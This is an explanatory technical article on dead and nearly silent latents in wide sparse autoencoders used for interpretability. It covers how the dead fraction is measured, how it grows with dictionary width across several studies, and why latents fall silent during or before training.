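# Dead latents in wide sparse autoencoders: how many there are and what they cost in capacity

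## What is a sparse autoencoder, and when is one of its latents dead?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. The SAE rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or even millions. A latent is one entry of that dictionary, together with the weights that detect it; many papers call it a "feature" and some call it a "neuron". Some latents, called dead latents, never respond to anything. They take up memory and computing time but add nothing to the description, so a dictionary with many of them has fewer useful entries than its nominal size suggests.

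### Why a dictionary holds more directions than the layer has dimensions

Single neurons, the coordinates of the activation vector, are poor units to study, even though they are the natural choice. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features (meaningful properties of the input) than it has neurons.

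The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature on the current input. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up part of the features it overlaps with. This interference would make the scheme fail if all the features were present at once.

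The hypothesis is that overlapping features are seldom confused if each is zero on most inputs, because two of them rarely appear together. The survey's smallest case has two features in a single dimension, where one pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. A reading of +3 then indicates the first feature and a reading of −2 the second, and only the rare input with both present causes confusion. A readout that sets negative values to zero can separate the two, and its error approaches zero as the features become rarer. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The gap remains with many features. A single linear map that recovers every combination of features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number present at once, while sparse optimisation needs a width only linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

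Recovering the features therefore requires a list of directions longer than the activation vector. The problem then has more unknowns than equations, so it has no unique answer unless we assume that nearly all the unknowns are zero. No one knows in advance how many features a layer holds, so the width of the dictionary is a guess. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

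### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ coordinates, and let $n$ be the width, the nominal number of latents. An SAE of the older kind, in the notation of Gao and colleagues, computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows of length $d$, and row $i$ is the direction that latent $i$ responds to. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ shifts the data before encoding, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per latent that makes it easier or harder to switch on. The quantity inside the large brackets is the pre-activation. ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, which gives $z$, the list of $n$ latent activations. Latent $i$ fires on $x$ when $z_i > 0$.

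The second equation is the decoder. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ columns of length $d$, and column $i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes when it fires. The decoder sums these contributions and adds back the shift to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

L1 training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1,$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latent activations and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that sets the price of activity. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active per input. That number of active latents, written L0, is what researchers usually care about, and L1 training controls it only indirectly. The penalty also shrinks the activations that survive. It has a loophole besides: the SAE could make every $z_i$ tiny and the decoder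 columns long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and the penalty near zero. Bricken and colleagues close it by holding each column at length one, and Templeton and colleagues by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

TopK training drops the penalty and imposes sparsity directly:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

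The function TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ on every input. (Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, which makes almost no difference because the $k$ largest entries are nearly always positive.) A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training, and the latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds that threshold. Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE without $b_{\text{enc}}$ amounts to a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly $k$ latents fire.

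Under L1 training, a latent does not fire when its pre-activation is zero or below. Under TopK, a latent can have a positive pre-activation on every input and still never fire, because $k$ other latents always have higher pre-activations.

### Dead on which sample?

A latent is dead on a sample of $N$ activation vectors if $z_i = 0$ for every vector in the sample. If $D$ of the $n$ latents are dead, the dead fraction is $D/n$ and the live count is $n - D$. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70 per cent dead, which can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The live count is an upper limit on the number of concepts, since two live latents may represent the same one.

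Dead latents may not always be a defect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, treats them as wasted capacity and a symptom of faulty training. Bricken and colleagues thought that, ideally, every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead, which is reasonable if the dictionary is wider than the layer requires. A dead latent receives no gradient from the ordinary loss, so we can't tell from its inactivity alone whether there was anything left for it to learn.

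The more immediate difficulty is that nobody can run an SAE on every possible input. "Dead" always means silent so far. Suppose that a latent fires on a randomly chosen token with probability $p$, and that tokens are independent. The chance that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has $p = 10^{-7}$. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, $pN = 1$ and the chance that it never fires is $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. Over 1 million tokens, the chance is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 per cent, so this working latent will usually look dead in the smaller sample.

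Tokens in real text are not independent, so a working latent is more likely to stay silent than the formula predicts. A latent for an obscure town will fire repeatedly in an article about the town and then not again for a long time. If a latent fires on average once in 10 million tokens, but in bursts of ten, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent over 10 million consecutive tokens, rather than the 37 per cent the formula gives. Shuffling helps only if the sample draws on many documents. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them, although their stated purpose was to diversify training batches, not to improve the count of dead latents.

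The most common window is 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over a sample of that size at the end of training. Gao and colleagues adopted the same window and also use it during training to decide which latents to help with an auxiliary loss. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses it too, but counts no latent as dead until training has covered 10 million activations. Bricken and colleagues had used a longer window of 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activation vectors at 8,192 per step.

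Simon and colleagues use two much shorter windows. During training, they flag a latent after it goes 256,000 examples without firing. They compute their reported dead fractions separately, on 100,000 held-out examples. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses an intermediate window of 5 million node embeddings, the weather model's counterpart to tokens. The table applies the formula above to these windows.

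| Window | Where it is in use | Chance of silence if the latent fires once in 10 million inputs | Once in 1 million | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 examples | Simon and colleagues, reported dead fractions | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 256,000 examples | Simon and colleagues, flag during training | 97% | 77% | 8% |
| 5 million node embeddings | *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
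| 10 million tokens | Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 37% | below 0.01% | practically 0 |
| About 102 million activations | Bricken and colleagues, resampling check | below 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

How much this matters depends on how many latents lie in the affected range. Consider a hypothetical dictionary in which the typical latent fires once in a million tokens and the base-10 logarithm of firing frequency is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 75 per cent of the latents would appear dead in a count over 100,000 tokens, about 42 per cent over 1 million and about 13 per cent over 10 million, even though all of them eventually fire.

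Simon and colleagues have good grounds for using a short window. They measured the dead fraction against the number of examples and found that it levels off at about 100,000 across the kinds of model they tested, so most latents still silent by then would evidently stay silent. But their standard dictionary has 8,192 latents with $k = 64$, so the average latent fires on 0.8 per cent of inputs and has ample opportunity to fire in 100,000 examples. The result cannot carry over to the widest dictionaries. A TopK SAE produces at most $kN$ firings on $N$ inputs, so at most $kN$ latents can count as live. With 16 million latents and $k = 32$, a sample of 100,000 tokens contains 3.2 million firings, and at least 80 per cent of the dictionary would count as dead even if training had gone perfectly.

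Two dead fractions are comparable only if they were measured on comparable samples, or if both counts have levelled off as the samples grew. For a finished SAE, too short a sample can only overstate the number of dead latents, because extending it can turn dead latents into live ones but never the reverse. During training, the count can also be too low, because the weights change within the window of tokens over which firing is tracked. A latent that last fired nine million tokens ago can still be counted as live even if it would never fire under the current weights.

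Criteria for dead latents also differ in ways other than the length of the window. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) resets latents with no activity in a sliding window of 1,000 training steps, so the number of inputs in the window depends on the batch size. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resets latents that fired fewer than five times in its window, which includes some that fire rarely but are not dead. A long window can also contain few distinct inputs. In the small-sample configurations of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, training cycles through 12,288 distinct activations, so a latent that stays silent for 10 million presentations has failed to fire on only those 12,288 inputs, each shown about 800 times.

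Leaving runs out of a plot can hide dead latents altogether. The weather-model paper plots sparsity against reconstruction error but omits any run in which the share of live latents never reaches 90 per cent. That is a fair way to compare working SAEs, but such a plot doesn't show how often training fails.

### Latents that are nearly silent

Checking a latent over a long window shows whether it ever fires, but not whether its firing is useful. Bricken and colleagues computed each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and plotted the densities on a logarithmic scale. Many of the plots had two humps, which in one run lay around $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. The researchers informally judged almost all latents in the higher-density hump to be interpretable and almost none in the lower-density hump, which they named the ultralow density cluster. Longer training killed more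 of the latents in this cluster. They concluded that some latents are "de facto dead" even though a count of dead latents misses them.

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an L1 SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model, using 2 billion tokens. He found no dead latents, but about 60 per cent of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed a separate hump in the distribution of firing frequencies. Of these rare latents, 97.5 per cent had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, where 1 means an identical direction. On one input, 95 per cent of them fired together. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely.

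So all 16,384 of this SAE's latents counted as live, but about 6,500 of them accounted for nearly all of its performance. The SAE recovered 92 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and 91 per cent after Nanda removed the cluster. Counting dead latents over any window in the table would have missed the problem, because by the end of training most of the cluster fired between 3 and 10 times per 100,000 tokens, or hundreds of times in a 10-million-token sample.

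Nanda's count of zero dead latents needs care, though. Every 120 million tokens, he reinitialised all latents with a frequency below $10^{-5}$, which removed dead latents along with rare ones. Late in training, the cluster drifted above the cut-off and was no longer reset. He also reports a bug that let the decoder columns change length, which interferes with the penalty in an L1 SAE. Bricken and colleagues used a more elaborate resetting scheme, and 4 per cent of the latents in their main run were dead and 7 per cent were ultralow-frequency. A follow-up comment under Nanda's post reports that the same settings on a two-layer model instead produced truly dead latents and few nearly silent ones. That run also used the layer's output in place of its neurons, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, latents that don't become useful can evidently end up either dead or nearly silent.

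The near-identical encoders puzzled Nanda, especially because a second SAE with a different random seed learned the same direction. Templeton, Batson and Henighan, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), propose an explanation. Some neurons in the layer are weakly active across the whole dataset, so they still provide a nearly constant input after the SAE subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$. If a latent puts weights of the opposite sign on these neurons, the result is a constant negative term that acts as a second negative bias. When a latent has no useful decoder direction, training only pushes it to fire less, which lowers its bias and builds up these weights. The same neurons are available to every such latent, so they all converge on one direction. On this account, the cluster consists of latents that the L1 penalty suppressed before they became useful. Templeton, Batson and Henighan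 present this as an early result, with some experimental confirmation on larger models.

Gao and colleagues found no second hump in their TopK SAEs, where the logarithm of firing frequency follows roughly a single bell curve. This is consistent with L1 pressure producing the hump but does not prove it, because their auxiliary loss also acts on any latent that has been silent for 10 million tokens, which raises frequencies at the lower end of the distribution. They also took their counts over 15 million tokens, in which a latent with a frequency of $10^{-7}$ would fire once or twice, so the shape of the curve below that frequency is largely unmeasured.

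The single hump makes the definition of death harder to apply. When the histogram has two well-separated humps, a researcher can put the cut-off anywhere in the gap between them, and its exact position hardly matters. A bell curve has no such gap, so a window of 10 million tokens separates latents that fire at nearly equal frequencies. The peak of the curve also moves towards lower frequencies as the dictionary widens with $k$ held fixed, because the same $k$ firings per token are spread over more latents and the average frequency must fall. A fixed window therefore counts more of the rare latents as dead in a wider dictionary, and they may account for part of any rise in the dead fraction with width. Counting the dead latents of the same SAE over two samples, one ten times as long as the other, would show how large that part is.

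## How large a share of latents is dead at large width?

The dead share rose steeply with width in the three L1 dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. In their 10-million-token test, roughly 2 per cent of latents were dead at a width of 1,048,576, 35 per cent at 4,194,304 and 65 per cent at 33,554,432. All three were trained on the model's mid-network residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

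Multiplying each width by its live share gives about 1.03 million, 2.73 million and 11.7 million live latents. Templeton and colleagues round the last figure to 12 million. The widest dictionary has the largest dead share but also the most live latents. It has 29.4 million more latents than the middle dictionary, but only 9 million more live ones.

### How fast the live count grows

A power law is a compact way to describe this growth. Suppose that the live count $A$ grows with width $n$ as $A \propto n^{\alpha}$. Any two dictionaries in a series then give an estimate of the exponent:

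$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(A_2/A_1)}{\ln(n_2/n_1)}.$$

The dead fraction stays the same as the dictionary widens if $\alpha = 1$, and extra width adds no live latents if $\alpha = 0$. The Sonnet figures give $\alpha = 0.70$ both between the first two dictionaries and between the last two, so each doubling of the width raised the live count by about 60 per cent. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the dead shares are rounded. If the 35 and 65 per cent could each be off by 2.5 points, the second exponent could be between 0.65 and 0.75.

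The live fraction is $A/n$, which scales as $n^{\alpha-1}$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, this fraction falls as width grows, so the dead share passes one half and keeps rising as long as the trend holds. Interpolating between the two wider Sonnet dictionaries, the dead share reaches one half at about 10 million latents with a power law, or about 12 million with a straight line against the logarithm of width.

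No run in the series had that width. The crossing is calculated from rounded figures, and the runs also differed in training length. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of steps for the widest run from a scaling-law fit, which estimates the settings that reach the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. They also extrapolated from smaller runs to choose learning rates for the larger ones. The exponent of 0.70 therefore describes their whole procedure for scaling up, not the effect of width alone.

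Some of the rise must also come from the fixed window of 10 million tokens. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on the average token. For a rough estimate, we can take that number as 300 and assume that every latent works and that the base-10 logarithm of firing frequency follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier hypothetical example. About 1 per cent of the narrowest dictionary would then stay silent by chance, 4 per cent of the middle one and 18 per cent of the widest. A much broader bell curve would raise these figures, but it would also make more than 2 per cent of the narrowest dictionary look dead, which is more than Templeton and colleagues found. So unless the spread of frequencies grows with width, rare but working latents explain perhaps a quarter of the 65 per cent, and most of the rest really are dead.

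### The same trend at smaller widths

Dictionaries trained on other data show the same trend, often at widths hundreds of times smaller. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK dictionaries with $k = 32$ on gradients from an image-generating diffusion model. Each gradient describes how the embedding of one word in the prompt would have to change to move one generated picture towards another. For the word "monster", increasing the width from 2,048 to 65,536 raised the number of live latents from 1,497 to 9,228, but the dead share rose from about 27% to 86%.

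These counts are hard to compare with the ones for Sonnet. Skierś and colleagues call a latent active if it is among the top $k$ for at least one of the 50,000 gradients on which they trained the dictionary. The widest dictionary has more latents than training examples, so many of them may have had nothing distinct to learn. "Monster" also had the largest share of dead latents of the five words. In the main dictionaries, which have a width of 2,048, that share ranged from 8 per cent for "car" (1,880 live latents) to 30 per cent for "monster" (1,425 live latents).

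Language models allow a closer comparison. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of three widths on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and counted dead latents with the 10-million-token test. They used activations from the residual stream and from the attention output. A layer's attention block moves information between tokens, and its output is added to the residual stream. On the attention output of layer 7 with $k = 32$, 84.8 per cent of latents were dead at a width of 16,384, 90.3 per cent at 32,768 and 94.0 per cent at 65,536. Wang and colleagues connect these high shares to the low effective rank of attention outputs, which vary mostly along a limited set of directions.

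*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a shorter series for layer 27 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It uses BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch so that each input has $k$ active latents on average. With $k = 80$, tripling the width raised the dead share from 77.4 to 89.4 per cent. Training covered only 50 million tokens, compared with 800 million in the standard recipe of Wang and colleagues, so some of these latents might have become active with more training.

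The table converts each series to live counts, with the exponent calculated from its narrowest and widest dictionaries.

| Series | Width | Dead | Live latents | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream, L1 (Templeton and colleagues) | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 0.70 |
| | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million | |
| | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | |
| Diffusion-model gradients, $k = 32$ (Skierś and colleagues) | 2,048 | 26.9% | 1,497 | 0.52 |
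| | 4,096 | 45.6% | 2,228 | |
| | 8,192 | 61.5% | 3,151 | |
| | 16,384 | 72.6% | 4,488 | |
| | 32,768 | 80.1% | 6,523 | |
| | 65,536 | 85.9% | 9,228 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 attention output, $k = 32$ (Wang and colleagues) | 16,384 | 84.8% | 2,490 | 0.33 |
| | 32,768 | 90.3% | 3,175 | |
| | 65,536 | 94.0% | 3,919 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 residual stream, $k = 32$ (Wang and colleagues) | 16,384 | 27.0% | 11,959 | 0.54 |
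| | 32,768 | 45.7% | 17,793 | |
| | 65,536 | 61.3% | 25,343 | |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27, $k = 80$ (*Size Doesn't Matter*) | 16,384 | 77.4% | about 3,700 | 0.31 |
| | 49,152 | 89.4% | about 5,200 | |

In every series the live count was still growing at the largest width, but the rate of growth varied widely. Doubling the width added about 44 per cent to the live count for the diffusion-model gradients and about 25 per cent for the layer 7 attention output. Most series have only two or three widths, so the exponents summarise these runs but are not reliable enough to predict the live count in a much wider dictionary.

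The width at which half the latents are dead varies even more. Interpolated estimates are about 4,800 for the diffusion-model gradients, 39,000 for the layer 15 residual stream and 10 million for Sonnet. These estimates span a factor of about 2,000, so width alone is a poor guide to the share of latents that are dead. In the Qwen series and the layer 7 attention output, more than half the latents are already dead in the narrowest dictionary.

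In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries on a network that outlines brain tumours in medical images. The dictionaries had 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. The widest had a substantially higher share of dead latents, but this appears only in a bar chart, without usable numbers. The researchers chose the middle size.

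### At one width, anything from none to nearly all

The dead share can vary widely even at a fixed width. Wang and colleagues trained eighteen dictionaries with 65,536 latents each, on the attention output and the residual stream of three layers, with $k$ set to 32, 64 and 128 in each case. The dead share ranges from 0.02 to 94.0 per cent. The average is 41 per cent, but only one dictionary lies between 40 and 60 per cent. Nine are more than half dead, and five have under 1 per cent dead.

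Widening did not always raise the share either. On the layer 23 residual stream, with $k$ at 64 or 128, the share stayed at or below 0.15 per cent at all three widths.

The choice of $k$ matters about as much as the choice of layer. In the layer 15 residual stream, at 65,536 latents, the dead share fell from 61.3 to 18.8 to 0.4 per cent as $k$ rose from 32 to 64 to 128. In the wider Qwen dictionary, it fell from 89.4 to 31.2 per cent as $k$ rose from 80 to 240. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite trend. After 1 billion training tokens, 0.17 per cent of latents were dead at $k = 64$, 1.4 per cent at 128 and 69.3 per cent at 256.

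The share of dead latents can depend on which model the SAE is trained on. Simon and colleagues trained identical SAEs, with the same auxiliary losses, on the language model GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 per cent died on AlphaFold3.

The share of dead latents can differ widely even between runs with similar reported settings, so small differences between papers may mean little. In a separate comparison on the layer 15 attention output, with 32,768 latents, Wang and colleagues' plain TopK runs had 37 per cent dead at $k = 60$ and 27 per cent at $k = 70$. These figures suggest that about a third would be dead at $k = 64$, but the corresponding run in their width series, for which they describe the same recipe, had 55 per cent dead, some 20 points more.

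The measured share of dead latents also depends on when in training they are counted. The weather-model dictionaries in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* were trained with an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, and their live share rose during training. It rose much more slowly for small $k$, especially in wide dictionaries, so an early count would exaggerate the effect of width.

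### Wide dictionaries with few dead latents

Wide dictionaries need not have a high share of dead latents. In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported 7 per cent dead at 16 million latents with remedies in place, compared with up to 90 per cent without them. Wang and colleagues at first found 87 per cent dead among about 1 million latents trained on the layer 15 attention output, whereas only about 2 per cent were dead in the Sonnet dictionary of the same width. Attention outputs are evidently more prone to dead latents than Sonnet's residual stream, but a different initialisation and optimiser brought Wang and colleagues' share below 1 per cent.

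At modest widths, an auxiliary loss can keep the number of dead latents close to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, no run had more than 3 among its 16,384 latents at any recorded checkpoint.

Large public releases contain both kinds of dictionary. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) published 256 dictionaries, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They used no auxiliary loss because dead latents were "rarely an issue" in their runs. But they began training with thousands of latents active per input and reduced the number to $k$ over the first tenth of the steps, after noticing that with a fixed $k$ some latents stayed inactive until halfway through training.

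Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with He and colleagues', later evaluated the released dictionaries of 32,768 latents. They found markedly more dead latents in the dictionaries for attention outputs, at every layer, and in those for the last two MLP outputs (the MLP is the other main block of a layer). Counting the dead latents in a downloaded dictionary is therefore safer than relying on the collection's general description.

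### When "roughly half" is a fair description

Review articles repeat these figures without the conditions attached. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, puts dead features at up to 10–50 per cent of a poorly tuned SAE and credits Bricken and colleagues, whose main run had 4 per cent dead. The description "poorly tuned" also doesn't fit the worst Sonnet case, in which 65 per cent of the widest dictionary was dead even though Templeton and colleagues had chosen its training length to minimise the loss for its computing budget.

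The survey also suggests a looser criterion, under which a latent may count as dead if it fires on fewer than 0.01 per cent of tokens. Neel Nanda's SAE, which had no dead latents in the strict sense, would be about 60 per cent dead by this standard. The criterion doesn't work for very wide dictionaries. If at most 300 latents fire per token, no more than 3 million can each fire on 0.01 per cent of tokens, so at least 91 per cent of the widest Sonnet dictionary would count as dead, however well it was trained. The survey adds that the threshold should adapt to the setting.

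By the strict test, "roughly half" is a reasonable summary for an L1 dictionary of around 10 million latents trained the way Templeton and colleagues trained theirs. It also fits Wang and colleagues' plain TopK runs on the layer 15 attention output, where 49 per cent of 32,768 latents were dead at $k = 50$. But that match depends on the choice of $k$, since the share in the same comparison was 62 per cent at $k = 40$ and 19 per cent at $k = 80$.

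The share of dead latents in wide dictionaries varies too much for "roughly half" to hold in general. It was far below half in the dictionaries of 1 million and 16 million latents trained with effective remedies. With plain TopK training and a small $k$ on attention outputs, Wang and colleagues found that more than half the latents were already dead at a width of 16,384 in all three layers they tested.

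## Why does a latent fall silent and stay silent?

Training adjusts a latent only on inputs that make it fire, so a latent that fires on no inputs stops changing, even if it could have become useful. Training pushes some latents into this state, and others start in it. Silence at the start largely explains why so many more latents died on AlphaFold3 than on GPT-2.

### No firing, no gradient

At each step, training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Let $a_i$ be the pre-activation of latent $i$, $w_i$ its encoder row, $v_i$ its decoder column and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. On one input, the gradients under L1 training are

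$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{1}[a_i > 0]\,(\lambda - 2\,v_i\cdot e)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2\,z_i\,e.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[a_i > 0]$ equals 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. For a silent latent, the indicator and $z_i$ are both zero, so its encoder row, decoder column and entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ receive no gradient. A silent latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so a small change to its weights doesn't change the loss.

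A latent that fires rarely also gets no gradient from most batches, but it keeps learning because some later input will activate it. No input activates a dead latent, so it can return only if something other than its own weights changes. In its pre-activation, $w_i\cdot(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i$, the only such quantity is $b_{\text{pre}}$, which all latents share and which training continues to adjust. The activation vectors $x$ can't revive the latent because they come from a model whose weights are fixed.

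Under TopK training, the indicator equals 1 only if the latent's pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so an outranked latent receives no gradient even when its pre-activation is positive. The latents above it still receive gradients, and if their pre-activations fall far enough, the silent latent enters the top $k$ without any change in its own weights.

### How training silences a working latent

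Gao and colleagues saw latents stop firing at some point in training. The factor $\lambda - 2\,v_i\cdot e$ in the gradient shows how an L1 penalty can cause this. Here $v_i\cdot e$ is the component of the remaining error along the latent's decoder direction. Training raises the latent's activation when this component exceeds $\lambda/2$ and lowers it when the component is smaller. For a latent with a useless decoder direction, $v_i\cdot e$ averages about zero, so the penalty usually pushes the activation down, and each firing tends to make the next one less likely. Anthropic's researchers proposed this process for the ultralow density cluster.

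The penalty can silence useful latents too. Suppose a feature has strength $c$ on some input and only one latent represents it. If the latent's decoder column has length one, the loss is lowest when its activation is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. If the feature's strength never exceeds $\lambda/2$, the loss is lowest when the latent never fires. As $\lambda$ increases, the latents for weak features therefore fall silent first.

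Simon and colleagues isolated the effect of the L1 penalty in an SAE trained on one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They prepared the SAE so that no latent was dead at the start, then trained it with four penalty strengths from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$. At the highest strength, about 80 per cent of the latents died.

A large learning rate can have a similar effect by overshooting. An update that should only reduce a latent's activation may push its pre-activation below zero on every input. The latent then receives no gradients that could correct the overshoot.

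The evidence that overshooting kills latents is less clear. Simon and colleagues state that, on artificial data, changing the learning rate alone moved the dead share from near zero to over 90 per cent, whether or not they first subtracted the mean activation. But according to their caption for the same experiment, SAEs trained with the mean subtracted stayed below 6 per cent dead across two orders of magnitude of learning rate, while those trained without the subtraction were above 84 per cent dead at every rate except the highest. Overshooting is plausible, but these results don't establish how many latents it kills.

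The optimiser can make overshooting worse for latents that fire rarely. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and both averages shrink towards zero while a latent is silent. With the decay rates Anthropic uses (0.9 and 0.999), the first gradient after a very long silence moves a weight by about three times the learning rate, compared with about one learning rate per step under a steady gradient. The running average of the gradient then keeps moving the weight, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate, even if the latent never fires again. Simon and colleagues describe how a latent that briefly becomes active can receive such an oversized update and fall permanently silent again, and they credit earlier work by Trenton Bricken and others with identifying the problem.

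### Latents that are silent before training

Simon and colleagues found that, in the worst-affected SAEs, most latents were dead at random initialisation. They had expected unusual activations to distort the gradients and gradually break the encoder. In some layers, a few coordinates of the activation vector have large values that barely change from one token to the next. These values can determine whether a latent fires, regardless of the other coordinates.

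Their simplest example has one coordinate near 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate receives a constant +10 from it. Its encoder row has length one, so the other coordinates' combined contribution has a standard deviation of only about 1, and the latent fires on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the constant is −10 and no realistic input can bring the total above zero. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that coordinate respond to the content of the input.

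The same split works for any set of activations. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector. The biases are zero at initialisation, so

$$a_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on the input. To compare their typical sizes, Simon and colleagues define outlier severity as

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

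where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Only the length of $\mu$ matters, not the number of coordinates that contribute to it. One coordinate with a mean of 1,000 and ten coordinates with means of 316 give the same $\gamma$ if $\sigma$ is the same.

On real data, they rescale each token's vector to a common length before measuring $\gamma$. At initialisation, doubling a vector's length doubles all its pre-activations without changing their signs or order. Differences in length between tokens therefore don't affect which latents fire, but they inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too small. The correction is largest for vision models. In DINOv3-7B, one such model, layers with higher uncorrected $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead latents.

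### From γ to the share that starts out dead

The encoder rows start as random unit vectors. When the dimension $d$ is large, the projection of such a row onto a fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The signals have a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.

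A latent with a negative shift needs only one input with a large enough signal to fire. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the level that we would expect one input in $N$ to exceed. For the 100,000 inputs that Simon and colleagues use, $C = 4.26$. A latent's pre-activation is negative on all $N$ inputs if its shift lies below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $\sqrt{d}$ and gives

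$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the top $k$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can hardly change their order. Nearly the same $k$ latents then win on every input, and the bar for joining them is close to the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed. This bar lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. Using it in place of zero in the previous argument gives

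$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

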